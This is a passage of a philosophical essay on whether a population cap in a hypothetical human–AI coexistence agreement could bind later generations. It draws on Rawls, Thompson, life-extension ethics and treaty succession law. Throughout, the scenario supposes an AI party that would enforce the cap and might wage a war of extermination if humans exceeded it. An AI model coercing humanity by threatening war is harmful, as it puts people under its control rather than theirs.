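Some defenders of inherited commitments think it a mistake to treat generations as separate parties. Edmund Burke, whose defence of the settlement of 1688 Paine attacked, wrote in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that the state is a partnership of the dead, the living and the unborn, because its purposes take many generations to achieve. Burke thought that, unlike a partnership in pepper and coffee, it could not be dissolved whenever the partners pleased, and that only an overwhelming necessity could justify breaking it up. A lasting peace with AI fits this description quite well, since it would be the work of many generations, any of which could wreck it.

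But Burke's argument fits the signers' case poorly. He was defending old institutions against people who wanted to remake them, and a worldwide limit on births would be a larger innovation than anything the French revolutionaries attempted. If the unborn are already partners, the living have no obvious right to sign away the unborn's share. Burke also believed that the partnership belonged to a divine order above any human will. Readers who do not share that belief will want another reason why a partner who never chose to join may not leave.

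Janna Thompson, a philosopher at La Trobe University in Australia, begins *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity* (presented in extracts by the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life) with what she calls lifetime-transcending interests. These are concerns with things that happened before a person's life or may happen after it, such as a grandchild's welfare or the survival of a tradition. She argues that it is hard to live a meaningful life without any, so people have good reason to maintain practices that protect these interests.

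Thompson gives the example of an atheist who has to bury a devout aunt who wanted a Christian funeral with all her organs intact. The atheist would rather donate the organs, and the aunt can no longer care. But the atheist also has wishes about what happens after his own death and expects his survivors to respect them, which gives him a reason to support a general practice of respecting such wishes. Thompson can thus explain duties concerning the dead without claiming that anyone can harm them.

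She applies the same reasoning to political communities, whose governments make agreements that they expect later citizens to honour. She thinks those citizens should do so unless they have a good moral reason not to. Kwan adopts her term for such a group, a "temporally trustworthy" agent, which can carry long-term obligations and pass them to another group if it ceases to exist.

Probably the most persuasive argument for inheriting a population limit is that an AI party that expected to exist for centuries would have little reason to make peace with humans whose promises lapsed when they died. Later generations would also need a reputation for keeping promises, since they would want to make their own.

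Thompson, however, thinks some demands on successors are illegitimate, such as a demand that children share their parents' religion or continue their projects. She suggests that people decide what they may demand by asking what they would accept from their own predecessors. The signers could apply this test to the cap. Suppose the billion or so people alive in 1800 had promised a rival power that there would never be more than 2 billion humans, a number the world reached in the 1920s. If the rival had long since ceased to matter, hardly anyone today would feel obliged to keep the promise. If the rival still existed and were still keeping its side, the answer would be less obvious, but most people would surely expect a chance to renegotiate.

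In another of Thompson's examples, a city demolishes historic buildings that earlier generations had preserved as an inheritance. She argues that this wrongs the next generation, who never get the chance to value them. People who broke the peace would destroy an inheritance in much the same way. But people who made the cap permanent would also deprive their successors of the chance to find out whether they valued large families or a growing civilisation.

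Another problem for this view is that it is unclear whose promise the cap would be. Thompson and Kwan discuss political communities with institutions that can make promises, and humanity as a whole is not one of them. If 180 states ratified the agreement and a dozen refused, later generations in those dozen states would inherit no promise, yet the cap would count their children. The legal rules on when a new state keeps an old state's treaties also apply to states, not to humanity as a whole. Dividing the cap into national quotas would give each people a definite commitment to inherit, but it would also permanently fix each country's current share of the world's population.

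In *Freedom and Time* (2001), the American law professor Jed Rubenfeld makes the bolder claim that democracy consists in a nation's making lasting commitments and living up to them, rather than in government by the people's present will. On this view, a constitution is itself democracy over time. This is his answer to the question of why nine Supreme Court judges may overturn the choices of a democratic majority, which is the book's central question according to *Answering the Dispersed Self and Nation* (2015), a published response to it. If he is right, people who kept to an old population cap might be governing themselves and not merely obeying earlier generations.

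That description suits a bill of rights better than a cap enforced by machines. A nation lives up to its bill of rights when it obeys judges it could have defied. If the AI party simply prevented every birth above the limit, the people of 2490 would have no chance to live up to their commitment. The commitment would also have to express some purpose they could recognise as their own. People might come to see limiting their numbers as part of living decently beside other minds, but a limit their ancestors accepted only as a concession would not start out that way.

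### Rules that enable and rules that restrict

Defenders of lasting constitutions often argue that these constitutions increase the freedom of later generations. A constitution sets up the rights and institutions through which people make decisions together. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, argues that letting it expire for the sake of later people's self-determination would undermine that self-determination. Even people who want to change the rules need working institutions to do it. Rose adds that if a generation left its immediate successors entirely unbound, they would be free to bind everyone after them. Anyone who wants every generation to govern itself must therefore protect some rules from the generations in between. One such rule might be a ban on permanent population caps.

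Rules for elections show how the argument works. A society cannot choose a government by voting unless it has some way of settling who may vote and how officials count the votes. These rules restrict people, who may not vote twice or hold the poll on whatever day suits them, but they also make the choice possible. A population cap is different, because people can hold elections, pass budgets and argue about the future just as well without one. In itself, the cap creates no new way of deciding anything, and it removes one decision that later people might have wanted to make.

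The cap may make later elections possible by securing the peace, since people can't hold elections during a war of extermination. But paying tribute, disarming or giving up a continent would do the same if the AI party demanded one of those instead. The peace enables later choices, and the cap is a concession made to get it. That concession may be worth making, but the case for it depends on the danger, whereas election rules would be necessary even without enemies.

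Rose also thinks that constitutional commitments of this sort should be as few as possible, to avoid restricting later generations unnecessarily. A coexistence agreement based on that principle would most strongly protect the arrangements for keeping the peace, such as a forum for settling disputes and a procedure for changing the terms. The population limit itself, whether 9 billion or 11 billion, would be one of the terms that people could change.

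The idea of inheritance also supports letting later generations repeal the cap. If the woman born in 2470 belongs to the same people that signed, she and her contemporaries should inherit its powers as well as its obligations. Kwan points out that a democratic people is bound by its own laws even though it can repeal them at any time, so a cap could bind her without being permanent. The signers could weigh the peace against the burden of the cap and decide whether to accept. Defenders of a permanent cap have to explain why a single people should have that choice only once, several centuries before the burden is felt.

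## The view that the limit binds only if it is fair to every generation

A people free to reopen the agreement would still need a standard for judging whether to keep it, and one possible standard is fairness. On this view, the cap binds the woman born in 2470 if its terms are fair to both her generation and the signers, but signing cannot make unfair terms binding. Defenders of the view have to show that she would have accepted the cap if she had not known whether she would live in 2470 or among the signers, but not that she consented to it or inherited a promise.

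### Choosing without knowing one's generation

The philosopher John Rawls gave this test its standard form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or values, or which generation they belong to. Rawls calls this imagined choice the original position.

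The veil makes bargaining pointless, because people can't hold out for terms that favour them if they don't know which terms those are. Someone assessing the cap would have to consider that they might be a signer who wants three children, or part of a couple in the twenty-fifth century who are not allowed to have even one.

Nobody has ever made this choice, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Rawls agrees that his contract is purely hypothetical but thinks it still matters. He imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness in their society, and that behind the veil he would have chosen to maximise average happiness even at the risk of becoming a slave. Rawls thinks the slaves would be mistaken to reply that no such choice ever took place, and should instead reply that people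 behind the veil would have rejected the principle. Similarly, the woman born in 2470 can't dismiss the cap merely because she never agreed to it, but the signers have to show that she would have agreed rather than just assert it.

If the agreement is imaginary, something else must explain why someone born later has to comply with the limit. Rawls appeals to a natural duty to uphold just institutions, which binds people whether or not they have promised anything. The imagined choice only helps to identify which institutions are just. He thinks people who support a democratic constitution should usually obey its laws but may resist a law that is sufficiently unjust, so a slightly unfair cap might still bind later generations. But he gives majority decisions about posterity no special respect, partly because the people they injure are absent.

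A theory of this kind must also say who takes part in the choice and, as Arrhenius and Andersson stress in *Contractualism and Future Generations*, justify both whom it includes and whom it leaves out. Rawls rejects an assembly of everyone who will ever live because he thinks imagining one stretches fantasy too far. A practical objection to letting such an assembly choose a cap is that the cap affects how many people will ever live, so the members could not be listed until they had decided.

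The same question arises for the AI party. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, a person behind the veil might have to consider the possibility of being one, and would then care about the limit on AI copies too. A test that considers only humans can show at most that the cap is fair among humans.

### The just savings principle

In section 44 of his book, Rawls says that each generation must preserve the gains of culture, keep just institutions intact, and save some capital for the next, including knowledge and skills as well as machines. The just savings principle sets the amount. To choose this principle, the parties (Rawls's name for the people behind the veil) ask how much they would save at each stage of development if every other generation saved at the same rates. They balance what they would set aside for their children against what they would feel entitled to claim from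 their parents. The required rate is low for a poor society and rises as the society grows richer. Once just institutions are secure, the required net saving falls to zero, because Rawls does not think justice demands endless enrichment.

Rawls also says the parties must not care less about people merely because they live later. He thinks a generation that does so takes advantage of its position in time. So if the signers set the cap high enough that it burdens no one for four centuries, the delay does not make it any fairer.

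Room for growth under a population cap is a bit like capital, since a generation can use it up or leave some for its successors. Unlike invested capital, though, room under a permanent cap can't grow. People who save may make their successors richer than themselves, but people who leave room under the cap pass on only the growth they gave up.

Rawls saw a gap in his first argument for saving. The parties know that they are contemporaries, but not when they live. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. So if they care only about themselves, they will save nothing, whichever generation they turn out to be. Rawls closed the gap by assuming that they care about their immediate descendants, as heads of families do.

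As Picchio (2024) recounts in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, the philosopher Jane English complained that assuming the parties care about their children and grandchildren built the answer into the premises. The assumption would help even less with a population cap. It might make the parties wary of a low cap, but a cap that first restricted couples after four centuries would burden people some fifteen generations away.

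Rawls later dropped the appeal to family feeling. Instead, the parties must choose a savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Since they don't know which generation is theirs, they can't demand that their predecessors save while exempting themselves. Picchio notes that Rawls credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and acknowledged that English had developed it independently.

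In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen considers this an improvement but finds it hard to interpret, and reports that many philosophers think Rawls's attempts at a theory of justice between generations failed. The revised question is still useful to ask about a cap. The parties would have to say what rule on family size they would want every earlier generation to have followed, knowing they must follow it too.

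### Whether fairness requires repayment

Rawls admits, "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us." If justice holds only among people who can benefit one another, the people of 2490 cannot complain that the limit is unfair, which favors the signers because they would owe those people nothing.

Rawls replies that the direction of time is a natural fact, and so neither just nor unjust, but that institutions can deal with it unjustly. He allows for exchange between generations only in the imagined choice, where each party weighs the claims of a giver against those of a receiver.

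Other replies start from the fact that real generations overlap. *Justice Between Generations* (Meijers 2018) describes the suggestion that cooperation between old and young at each moment might form a chain reaching into the distant future. It also describes an argument by Anca Gheaus and Axel Gosseries that does not depend on repayment. Adults owe justice to today's children, who will one day owe it to their own children, so it would be wrong to leave today's children unable to meet that duty. On this argument, the signers would wrong their own children by making it impossible for them to treat the grandchildren fairly.

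Some philosophers prefer to repair the original position. Attas (2009), in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle*, accepts that relations between generations lack the mutuality a contract needs, but argues that the imagined choice can model that mutuality. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, responds to the same difficulty by reinterpreting and developing Rawls's theory. These replies seem reasonable, because people apply standards of fairness to those who can never repay them, and a test meant to remove the advantages of birth should not favor earlier generations.

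The first generation to save is a harder case, because it gives without having received. In Picchio's table of incomes, every generation gets 2 without saving. Under Rawls's rule, the first gets 1, the second 3, and all later ones 5. Parties following maximin, the policy of making the worst possible outcome as good as possible, would refuse to save, since the worst outcome is 2 without saving and 1 with it.

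Picchio thinks maximin is the wrong policy here. It makes sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is little to gain by taking a chance, and the worst outcome would be hardly acceptable. Modest saving meets only the first condition. Picchio therefore has the parties aim for the best possible outcome, or maximax, which leads them to save and to prefer continual economic growth to Rawls's rule, under which saving may stop.

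In *Just Savings and the Difference Principle*, Wall sees a deeper conflict between the savings principle and the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Wall thinks the basis of the savings principle gives a reason to replace the difference principle with something less egalitarian.

### What Rawls wrote about population size

*A Theory of Justice* discusses population mainly as a problem for utilitarians, and Rawls does not say how many people there should be. For example, people might have 10 units of well-being each in a population of 8 million, and 7 each in a population of 12 million. Growth from 8 to 12 million would then raise total well-being from 80 million units to 84 million, although the average person would have less. Anyone who wants the largest total should favour this growth, and any further growth that still raises the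 total. Rawls thinks that the parties would reject the principle of maximising total well-being and want some minimum for the average.

*Citizens in Appropriate Numbers* (Meijers 2017) collects Rawls's other scattered remarks. In 1972, Rawls told the economist Partha Dasgupta that applying his theory to population size made him uneasy. In a 1974 letter to another economist, Edmund Phelps, he doubted that his view could determine an optimum population, because he had meant it to apply to savings with population "more or less given".

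In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls said governments were responsible for the size of their populations and warned them not to overburden their land and economy. But he thought harsh limits on family size, such as China's, were unnecessary, and that the simplest and most acceptable policy was to establish equal justice for women.

Meijers develops these remarks into the position that no population size is uniquely just, but some are too large or too small. The land and economy must be able to meet everyone's basic needs indefinitely, and just institutions must be able to survive. Limits of 9 billion and 11 billion could both meet these conditions, so the signers could not use this position to choose between them. The position also leaves open whether a government may enforce a limit, since Meijers thinks some means of reaching a desirable population would violate basic liberties.

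These conditions require only that later people have enough, which may be too weak a requirement. Meijers imagines 10 million people who inherit a rich world, spend its wealth on champagne and fireworks, leave resources for only 1 million, and restrict births so that the next generation numbers exactly 1 million. Their conduct passes a basic-needs test. Meijers thinks that such a steep fall in population might well endanger just institutions, but that a controlled decline might be permissible.

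If having enough were all that mattered, the signers could keep most of the advantages for themselves, as long as their descendants lived decently under just institutions. People who think a cap must be fair to every generation need a more demanding test, such as whether people would accept the cap if they didn't know when they would live. Rawls says that no generation has stronger claims than any other.

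### Sharing the room for growth

Suppose a society of 8 million people accepts a cap of 12 million. For simplicity, assume that only one generation is alive at a time, everyone forms a couple, and all children survive. The signers form 4 million couples and average three children a couple, so they have 12 million children and fill the cap. Each later generation consists of 6 million couples, who can average only two children.

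The signers could have divided the room for growth in other ways. The table gives the average number of children per couple under four rules.

| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventual population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signers take all the room | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 million |
| Each generation fills half the remaining room | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.09 | 2.04 | Just under 12 million |
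| Ten generations grow at the same rate | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 12 million |
| Everyone starts at replacement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 million |

The signers have a better defence than one might expect. No rule can let every generation average 2.1 children, or any other fixed number above two, because the population would eventually exceed any cap. If each generation fills half the remaining room, the average stays above two but falls towards it. Even if the signers had started at replacement, later couples would have averaged two. If family size were all that mattered, parties who looked only at the worst-placed generations would see almost no difference between the four rules.

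How resources are allotted also matters, though. If humanity has a fixed collective share, each person in a population of 12 million gets only two-thirds of what each signer had. The signers would then have both larger families and larger shares than later people. If resources are instead guaranteed to each person, later people would lose nothing in this way.

Starting at replacement is the only one of these rules that gives every generation the same family size, but it leaves 4 million places empty forever. Rawls assumes that the parties are not envious, so they would not give up a benefit just to stop others from having it. They might still choose replacement to get larger individual shares or spare room for emergencies.

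Sharing the room for growth under the limit looks fairer than letting the generation that signs the agreement take it all. But it cannot be shared equally forever, because dividing it among an unlimited number of generations would leave each with nothing. If ten generations share it by growing at the same rate, about one couple in twelve can have a third child, and the eleventh generation must return to two children per couple. If each generation instead fills half the remaining room, some is always left for the next, but the first still gets the most.

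Rawls's revised question helps less than it seems to, because every generation could also follow the rule "fill whatever room you find," which produces the signers' plan. Only a party who turned out to live later would want earlier people to have followed a more sparing rule. Picchio's maximax policy would be worse. Saving mostly benefits later generations, but under this cap the first generation has the best position, so parties who aimed for the best possible outcome would give all the room to the signers.

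The original method in section 44 seems more useful here. The parties ask what they would leave their children and what they would claim from their parents. If they would object to finding no room left, they have to leave some themselves. So they would probably reject the signers' plan and accept some form of sharing, though the method doesn't show how fast the room should run out. They could also accept a cap of 12 million but object to how the signers used it.

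### Longer lives under the same cap

Longer lives also mean fewer births once a population reaches its limit. A society capped at 12 million can have 150,000 births a year if people live 80 years (12 million divided by 80), but only 15,000 if they live 800. Couples could still average two children over a lifetime, but the share of the population under 18 would fall from 22.5% to 2.25%.

The change from short lives to long ones would be much harsher. Suppose the population is at the cap and spread evenly across the ages from 0 to 80 when a treatment extends everyone's life to 800. Nobody would die of old age for 720 years, so the only births would replace people who died of other causes. The older signers would already have had their three children and would keep their places for centuries. A girl of ten would have almost no chance of becoming a mother for 720 years. People who did not know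 which position they would be in would be unlikely to agree to this.

Philosophers who study life extension have considered a similar conflict without a cap. A World Economic Forum article (2018) says that Peter Singer and Walter Glannon, among others, fear severe overpopulation, and that some philosophers would respond by limiting the number of children. John K. Davis, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, and his co-author Davoudpour worked out how strict that limit might have to be. In Orbiter's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, Davis reports that if people lived 150 years and women averaged half a child each, the population would rise by a third for a few generations and then decline. That rise would fit under a cap of 12 million if the population started at 8 million, but a population already at 12 million would exceed the cap despite the very low birth rate.

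Davis proposes a policy, Forced Choice, that would make people choose between extending their lives and having children freely. Writing for Big Think, Davis compares it with China's one-child policy, which many people consider an unacceptable intrusion, and then turns to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which governments may restrict liberty to prevent harm to others. The comparison is not entirely fair to Forced Choice, because people who declined life-extension treatment would escape the limit. A full population cap would still limit them, since a couple who planned to die at 80 would need two free places to have two children.

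Forced Choice links the burden to the benefit, which people behind the veil of ignorance would probably like. Over 800 years, a cap of 12 million has room for 120 million lives of 80 years or 12 million lives of 800, so someone who chooses the longer life takes up ten times as much room. But a man of 70 with three grown children would give up almost nothing under the policy, while a woman of 20 would have to give up either the children she hoped for or centuries of life. A fairer version would count the children people already had.

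The British bioethicist John Harris considered a more drastic solution in *Intimations of Immortality* (2000). A society might decide how long it was reasonable for people to live and then ensure that they died at that age to make room for others. Harris called this "generational cleansing" and thought it would be very hard to justify. Few people would choose it behind the veil of ignorance, where they would have to imagine being told that they must die.

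Davis and Davoudpour also discuss the objection that life extension is wrong because societies will probably fail to limit births. Davis rejects this conclusion in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*. Under a coexistence agreement, the AI party might be able to enforce the limit reliably, but that would not settle whether the old or the young should give way.

A cap could also rise as lives grew longer, although keeping 150,000 births a year with 800-year lives would require a cap of 120 million. An AI party worried about land or energy might reasonably refuse that. Still, the parties know that lifespans can change, so they would have good reason to reject a fixed number set without regard to this.

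### Whether danger could justify an unequal cap

If refusing the cap meant risking a war of extermination, the parties would have a strong reason to agree to it. The conditions that Picchio finds missing in the case of saving would be much closer to holding, because people can hardly accept extinction and a few more births would be a small gain by comparison. Cautious parties would probably agree to even a low cap.

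People who would accept a cap of 12 million to avoid war would not necessarily let the signers take all the room for growth. An AI party that would go to war if the population exceeded the cap has no obvious interest in which generation fills the places below it. The danger of war may justify the cap, but the signers would need a separate argument for averaging three children while everyone after them averaged two.

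Rawls gives a test for such arguments in discussing the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that the unequal wealth of the nineteenth century had made rapid investment possible. Rawls says this could excuse the hardships of the poor only if the poor themselves would have been worse off under any real alternative. Benefits to later generations would not be enough. Under the cap, later generations are the ones who lose, so the signers would have to show that any fairer division would have left those generations even worse off.

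They might be able to show this in some cases. Meijers points out that complex modern societies depend on specialised work and so need fairly large populations. If 8 million people were too few to keep their institutions going, rapid early growth would benefit everyone who came later. Having three children would then be a contribution by the signers as well as a privilege.

The case is more troubling if the signers would refuse to ratify the agreement unless they could have three children each. The unequal cap might then be the only way to get peace, and later generations might well prefer it to a war. But it would be the only way because the signers had refused fairer terms, so they could hardly use that fact to justify their advantage. Their descendants would be right to call the terms unfair even if they were glad of the peace.

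Rawls holds that people may tolerate an injustice only when it is necessary to avoid a greater one. If the AI party would still attack in 2490, the woman born in 2470 would have a serious reason to keep to the limit. If the danger had passed, she would no longer have that reason and could ask for a new division of whatever room the two sides could now agree on.

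## Whether a later generation is like a new state or the same state

In his 1789 letter, Jefferson held that, by the law of nature, one generation relates to another as one independent nation does to another. France does not owe Spain's debts, so on this view the French of 1789 did not owe their grandparents' debts. Jefferson saw "no umpire but the law of nature" between generations, as between nations.

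A later generation lives on the earlier one's land and under institutions it left behind, so it is more like a state that takes over another state's territory than like a neighbour on separate land, as France is to Spain. International law has rules on whether such a state must keep its predecessor's treaties, and these can be used to test Jefferson's claim. People born after the signing may be free of the cap if they resemble the citizens of a new state, but they remain bound by it if they resemble the citizens of an old state that has changed its government.

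### The same state with different people

State succession occurs when one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory's international relations. *State Succession in Treaties* (Zimmermann and Devaney, 2019) explains that revolutions, coups, military occupations and even the collapse of all effective government do not count as succession. The state remains the same in each case and keeps its treaties. The gradual replacement of a population by its children is a much smaller event than a revolution, and international lawyers do not treat it as succession. England and Portugal, for example, have been allies by treaty since 1386. They have renewed the alliance several times, but nobody supposes that it lapsed whenever the last person alive at a signing died.

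Jefferson himself relied on this rule less than four years after his letter. In April 1793 he was George Washington's secretary of state, and the French had recently executed their king. Alexander Hamilton, the secretary of the treasury, argued that the United States could renounce or suspend its treaties with France because the monarchy that signed them was gone. In an opinion reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Jefferson-Hamilton Debate*, Jefferson replied that the United States had made its treaties with the French nation, not with Louis Capet. He argued that a nation may change its agents and its form of government at will, but what those agents did under its authority remains the nation's act and still binds it. He quoted the Dutch jurist Grotius, who thought a treaty with a free people lasts because the same body remains when its head changes.

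The opinion does not flatly contradict the letter, since the treaties dated from 1778 and were 15 years old, within Jefferson's limit of 19. But he relied instead on the lasting identity of the nation. If a nation can outlive its king and constitution, it is hard to see why its promises should end when half of its adults have died. Even in 1793 he described a society's duties as the sum of its members' duties, which leaves it unclear how they could pass to later members.

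This rule helps defenders of the cap more than any other in treaty law, but it concerns only legal validity and assumes that the state still exists. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, so by 2490 many of the states that signed a coexistence agreement would probably have split, merged or disappeared. For their people, the rules on new states would apply directly, not just by analogy.

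### What a new state inherits

The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, drafted those rules, and a diplomatic conference adopted them in 1978 as the Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties. Under Article 16, the clean-slate rule for former colonies, a treaty does not bind a newly independent state merely because it applied to the territory before independence. Article 34 sets the opposite rule for states formed when part of a state separates or the whole state breaks up. The old treaties continue to bind each new state unless the states concerned agree otherwise, or applying a treaty to the new state would defeat its purpose or radically change the conditions for its operation.

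Articles 11 and 12 make exceptions for land. The creation of a new state does not in itself affect a boundary that a treaty has fixed, or rights and restrictions that a treaty has attached to one territory for the benefit of another. These exceptions also apply to former colonies.

States have followed some of these rules much more closely than others. The table summarises Zimmermann and Devaney's account.

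| Event | Rule in the Convention | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A colony becomes independent | Old treaties do not bind it (Article 16) | The few cases since 1978 largely follow the rule |
| A state breaks up completely | Old treaties continue (Article 34) | Gives the rule some support |
| Part of a state leaves and the rest carries on | Old treaties continue (Article 34) | Too mixed to establish a general rule |
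| A treaty has fixed a boundary | The boundary stays (Article 11) | Firmly supports the rule |
| A treaty has attached rights or restrictions to land | They stay (Article 12) | Supports the rule |

The Convention took 18 years to enter into force. *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists only 23 states for which the Convention is in force, or about one in eight of the UN's members. Other states have to rely on custom, the practices that states generally follow because they regard them as law.

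The Convention's rules on what a new state inherits do not bind a new state, because it cannot have joined the Convention before it existed. The French jurist Brigitte Stern has called this further weakness the Convention's hidden defect. The drafters partly remedied it by letting a state apply the Convention to its own creation afterwards. Slovakia and the Czech Republic have both made declarations doing so, but these take effect only towards states that accept them.

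A coexistence agreement would have the same defect. The signers could add a clause saying that it binds all later generations, but a later person who doubts that they could bind her to the population cap has the same reason to doubt the clause. Any duty later people have to keep inherited promises must come from something other than an inherited promise.

### The dams on the Danube

The leading case on these rules concerns a 1977 treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then under communist rule. They agreed to build locks and power plants on the Danube at Gabčíkovo, now in Slovakia, and at Nagymaros in Hungary. They would pay for the works jointly and run them as a single system. After intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in 1989 and then abandoned it. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute that it could operate alone. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days'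 notice that it was ending the treaty, and in October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted most of its water. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of that year.

In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice found that both sides had broken the treaty and that Hungary had not validly ended it. The court held, by twelve votes to three, that Slovakia had become a party on 1 January 1993, its first day as a state. It told the two governments to negotiate in good faith on how to achieve the treaty's aims.

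Hungary had argued that the treaty ended when Czechoslovakia did, because no rule passes a bilateral treaty to a new state without the other party's consent. Slovakia relied on both Article 34 and Article 12. The judges left open whether Article 34 had become customary law. They concluded that the treaty had created rights and duties attached to a particular stretch of the Danube. Under the principle in Article 12, such a treaty stays in force whoever governs the banks.

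The case therefore gives less support to inherited commitments than the result suggests. The judges held a new state to a treaty about a river and left open whether other kinds of treaty would bind it too. Nor did they impose a predecessor's promise on an unwilling state, because Slovakia wanted the treaty. Hungary was trying to get out of it, and Hungary was the same state that had signed, although an elected government had since replaced its communist one. The two governments had also agreed beforehand to treat Slovakia as the sole successor to Czechoslovakia's rights and obligations in the project.

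Hungary signed the treaty and Slovakia wanted the dams, but the woman born in 2470 neither signed the agreement nor wants the limit. The closest comparison would be a Slovakia that had asked to be free of the treaty. It would presumably have lost under Article 12, because the principle applies whatever the new state wants. But the principle would have applied because the treaty concerned a river that Hungary also used.

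### Two-sided bargains and new partners

Dumberry (2015), in *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties*, argues that the Convention is wrong to make ordinary bilateral treaties pass automatically when a state breaks up or part of it separates. Dumberry begins with the rule for former colonies in Article 24, under which a bilateral treaty continues after independence only if the new state and the other party agree, expressly or by their conduct. The drafters based this rule on what they called the "personal equation". Two states make a bilateral treaty with each other in mind, whereas many states join a multilateral treaty for some general interest. If state A made a bargain with state B, nobody can infer that A would have offered the same terms to state C, which may be smaller, poorer or less friendly.

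That reason has nothing to do with colonies. Dumberry sees no logic in requiring A's consent when C used to be a colony and ignoring it when C used to be a province. The drafting history suggests an oversight. In early reports to the Commission, the reasons for requiring consent appeared under a heading on new states in general. In 1972 the Commission moved those reasons to a new part that dealt only with former colonies, and it barely mentioned bilateral treaties when it discussed the article on separation.

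Dumberry also appeals to practice since the Cold War. The Czech Republic favoured continuity, but it negotiated with every treaty partner, and nearly all the treaties remained in force. Austria preferred a clean slate. This evidence is weaker than Dumberry takes it to be, because states may negotiate to confirm what they already think the law requires. Still, if treaties passed automatically, Austria's preference should not have mattered, and the bargaining between governments over the outcome supports Dumberry's view. In 2013, an arbitral tribunal deciding whether a treaty between China and Laos applied in Macao took a middle position. It considered it excessive to say that all bilateral treaties are too personal to survive a succession, and preferred to decide case by case.

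A coexistence agreement would have two sides, humans and AI, even if 180 governments signed for the human side. If each generation were a new state, Dumberry's rule would release the people of 2490 from the cap, and the AI party from keeping the peace and honoring the secure share of resources, until the two sides agreed again.

A clean slate is much safer for a new state than it would be for a new generation. General international law, including the ban on the use of force, still protects a state that begins without treaties. Humans who lost their agreement with the AI party might have no other law to protect them. People who dislike the cap would therefore do better to ask for a right to renegotiate it while the peace continues than to claim that the whole agreement has lapsed.

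Article 24 offers one way to avoid a gap. If humans in the twenty-fifth century kept drawing their share and observing the limit, and the AI party kept the peace, both might have taken over the agreement by conduct. This resembles Madison's tacit assent, but silence would not be enough, because both parties would have to act as if the agreement held. Hume's objection would still apply if the humans thought they had no choice.

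The personal equation probably does not have much force between generations, though. State A may never have expected to deal with state C, but an AI party that signs a permanent agreement with humans knows that they will die and their children will take their places, so it has chosen to deal with a succession of generations. The argument that frees new states therefore gives little reason to treat the people of 2490 as a new party.

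### Limits on land and limits on births

Because of the exceptions for land, the terms of the agreement may need to be considered one by one. Suppose it reserves most of the world's deserts for the AI party's solar plants and leaves the rest of the land to humans. That division resembles a boundary, and a promise not to build anything that would shade the plants resembles a restriction under Article 12. By the legal analogy, both would pass to later people even if each generation counted as a newly independent state.

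Private law makes a similar distinction. Someone who buys a farm usually has to respect a neighbour's right of way across it, because that right is attached to the land. The buyer does not have to keep the previous owner's promise to teach the neighbour's children the piano, which was a personal commitment. A limit on births looks much more like the personal promise, because it governs what people do with their own bodies and families and would still apply to them if they moved to another country.

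Drafters could try to tie the cap to territory by limiting the number of people on the land that humans keep. The Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland, offer a loose precedent. In 1856 Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify the islands. Finland acquired them when it became independent in 1917, and in 1920 a commission of jurists appointed by the League of Nations concluded that the restriction applied to any state that possessed them. If a new state can inherit a ban on fortresses, it might seem able to inherit a limit on population density.

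Whether that works depends on why the AI party wants the limit. If crowded human land would drain the rivers or overheat the air that its own installations need, the cap protects one territory by restricting the use of another, as Article 12 requires. If the AI party fears a large rival, it cares about how many humans there are, wherever they live, and the reference to land hides that purpose. The Åland restriction also applied to what governments built and did not prevent islanders from having children.

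The law may preserve some of the agreement's benefits more readily than the population cap. UN human rights bodies have said that a successor state must always honour its predecessor's human rights treaties, because these give rights to the people living there. Zimmermann and Devaney doubt that this has yet become a customary rule. If it has, and if the secure share of resources belonged to each person, later humans might claim to inherit the share without the cap.

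The AI party would object that it had promised the one in return for the other. Recent experience with investment treaties suggests that the objection would succeed. These treaties also give rights to private persons within a bargain between two states, and some lawyers have argued that the treaties should therefore survive a succession. States have instead preferred to keep control and negotiate with each partner.

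Legal categories would produce some strange results if they decided who had to obey the cap. If a country split in 2300 and the part that left started with a clean slate, a woman living there in 2490 would be free of the cap. Her cousin across the new border would still be bound, although their great-grandparents had voted for it together. People might divide a country just to escape the cap. Under Article 34 both women would inherit it, but practice only partly supports that rule. Either way, the border has little to do with whether anyone had the right to bind them.

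### Why colonies began with a clean slate

Although the personal equation explains the rule for bilateral treaties, the general clean slate for colonies rested on self-determination. Dumberry describes how new Asian and African states in the 1960s and 1970s challenged a body of law that had sanctioned their subjection. Colonial powers had made treaties for them without giving their peoples any real control. If independence had left all those treaties in place, the new states would have had new governments but largely the same obligations. The drafters therefore put a new state's freedom above its treaty partners' interest in stable agreements.

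In 1974 the Commission proposed to extend the clean slate to some regions that broke away from ordinary states. A region qualified if its separation was essentially like decolonisation, which depended largely on whether the region had effectively taken part in making the old state's treaties. It would inherit those treaties if it had shared in the decisions, but not if others had ruled it from outside. Delegates from developing countries complained that the proposal favoured secessionists, and the conference removed it in 1978. Their objection was political and did not refute the idea behind the test.

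Later generations most obviously resemble colonies in that they did not take part in making the agreements that would bind them. The woman born in 2470 had no part in making the population agreement, and neither did anyone she ever met. If lack of participation is enough for a clean slate, her claim to one is stronger than that of most provinces.

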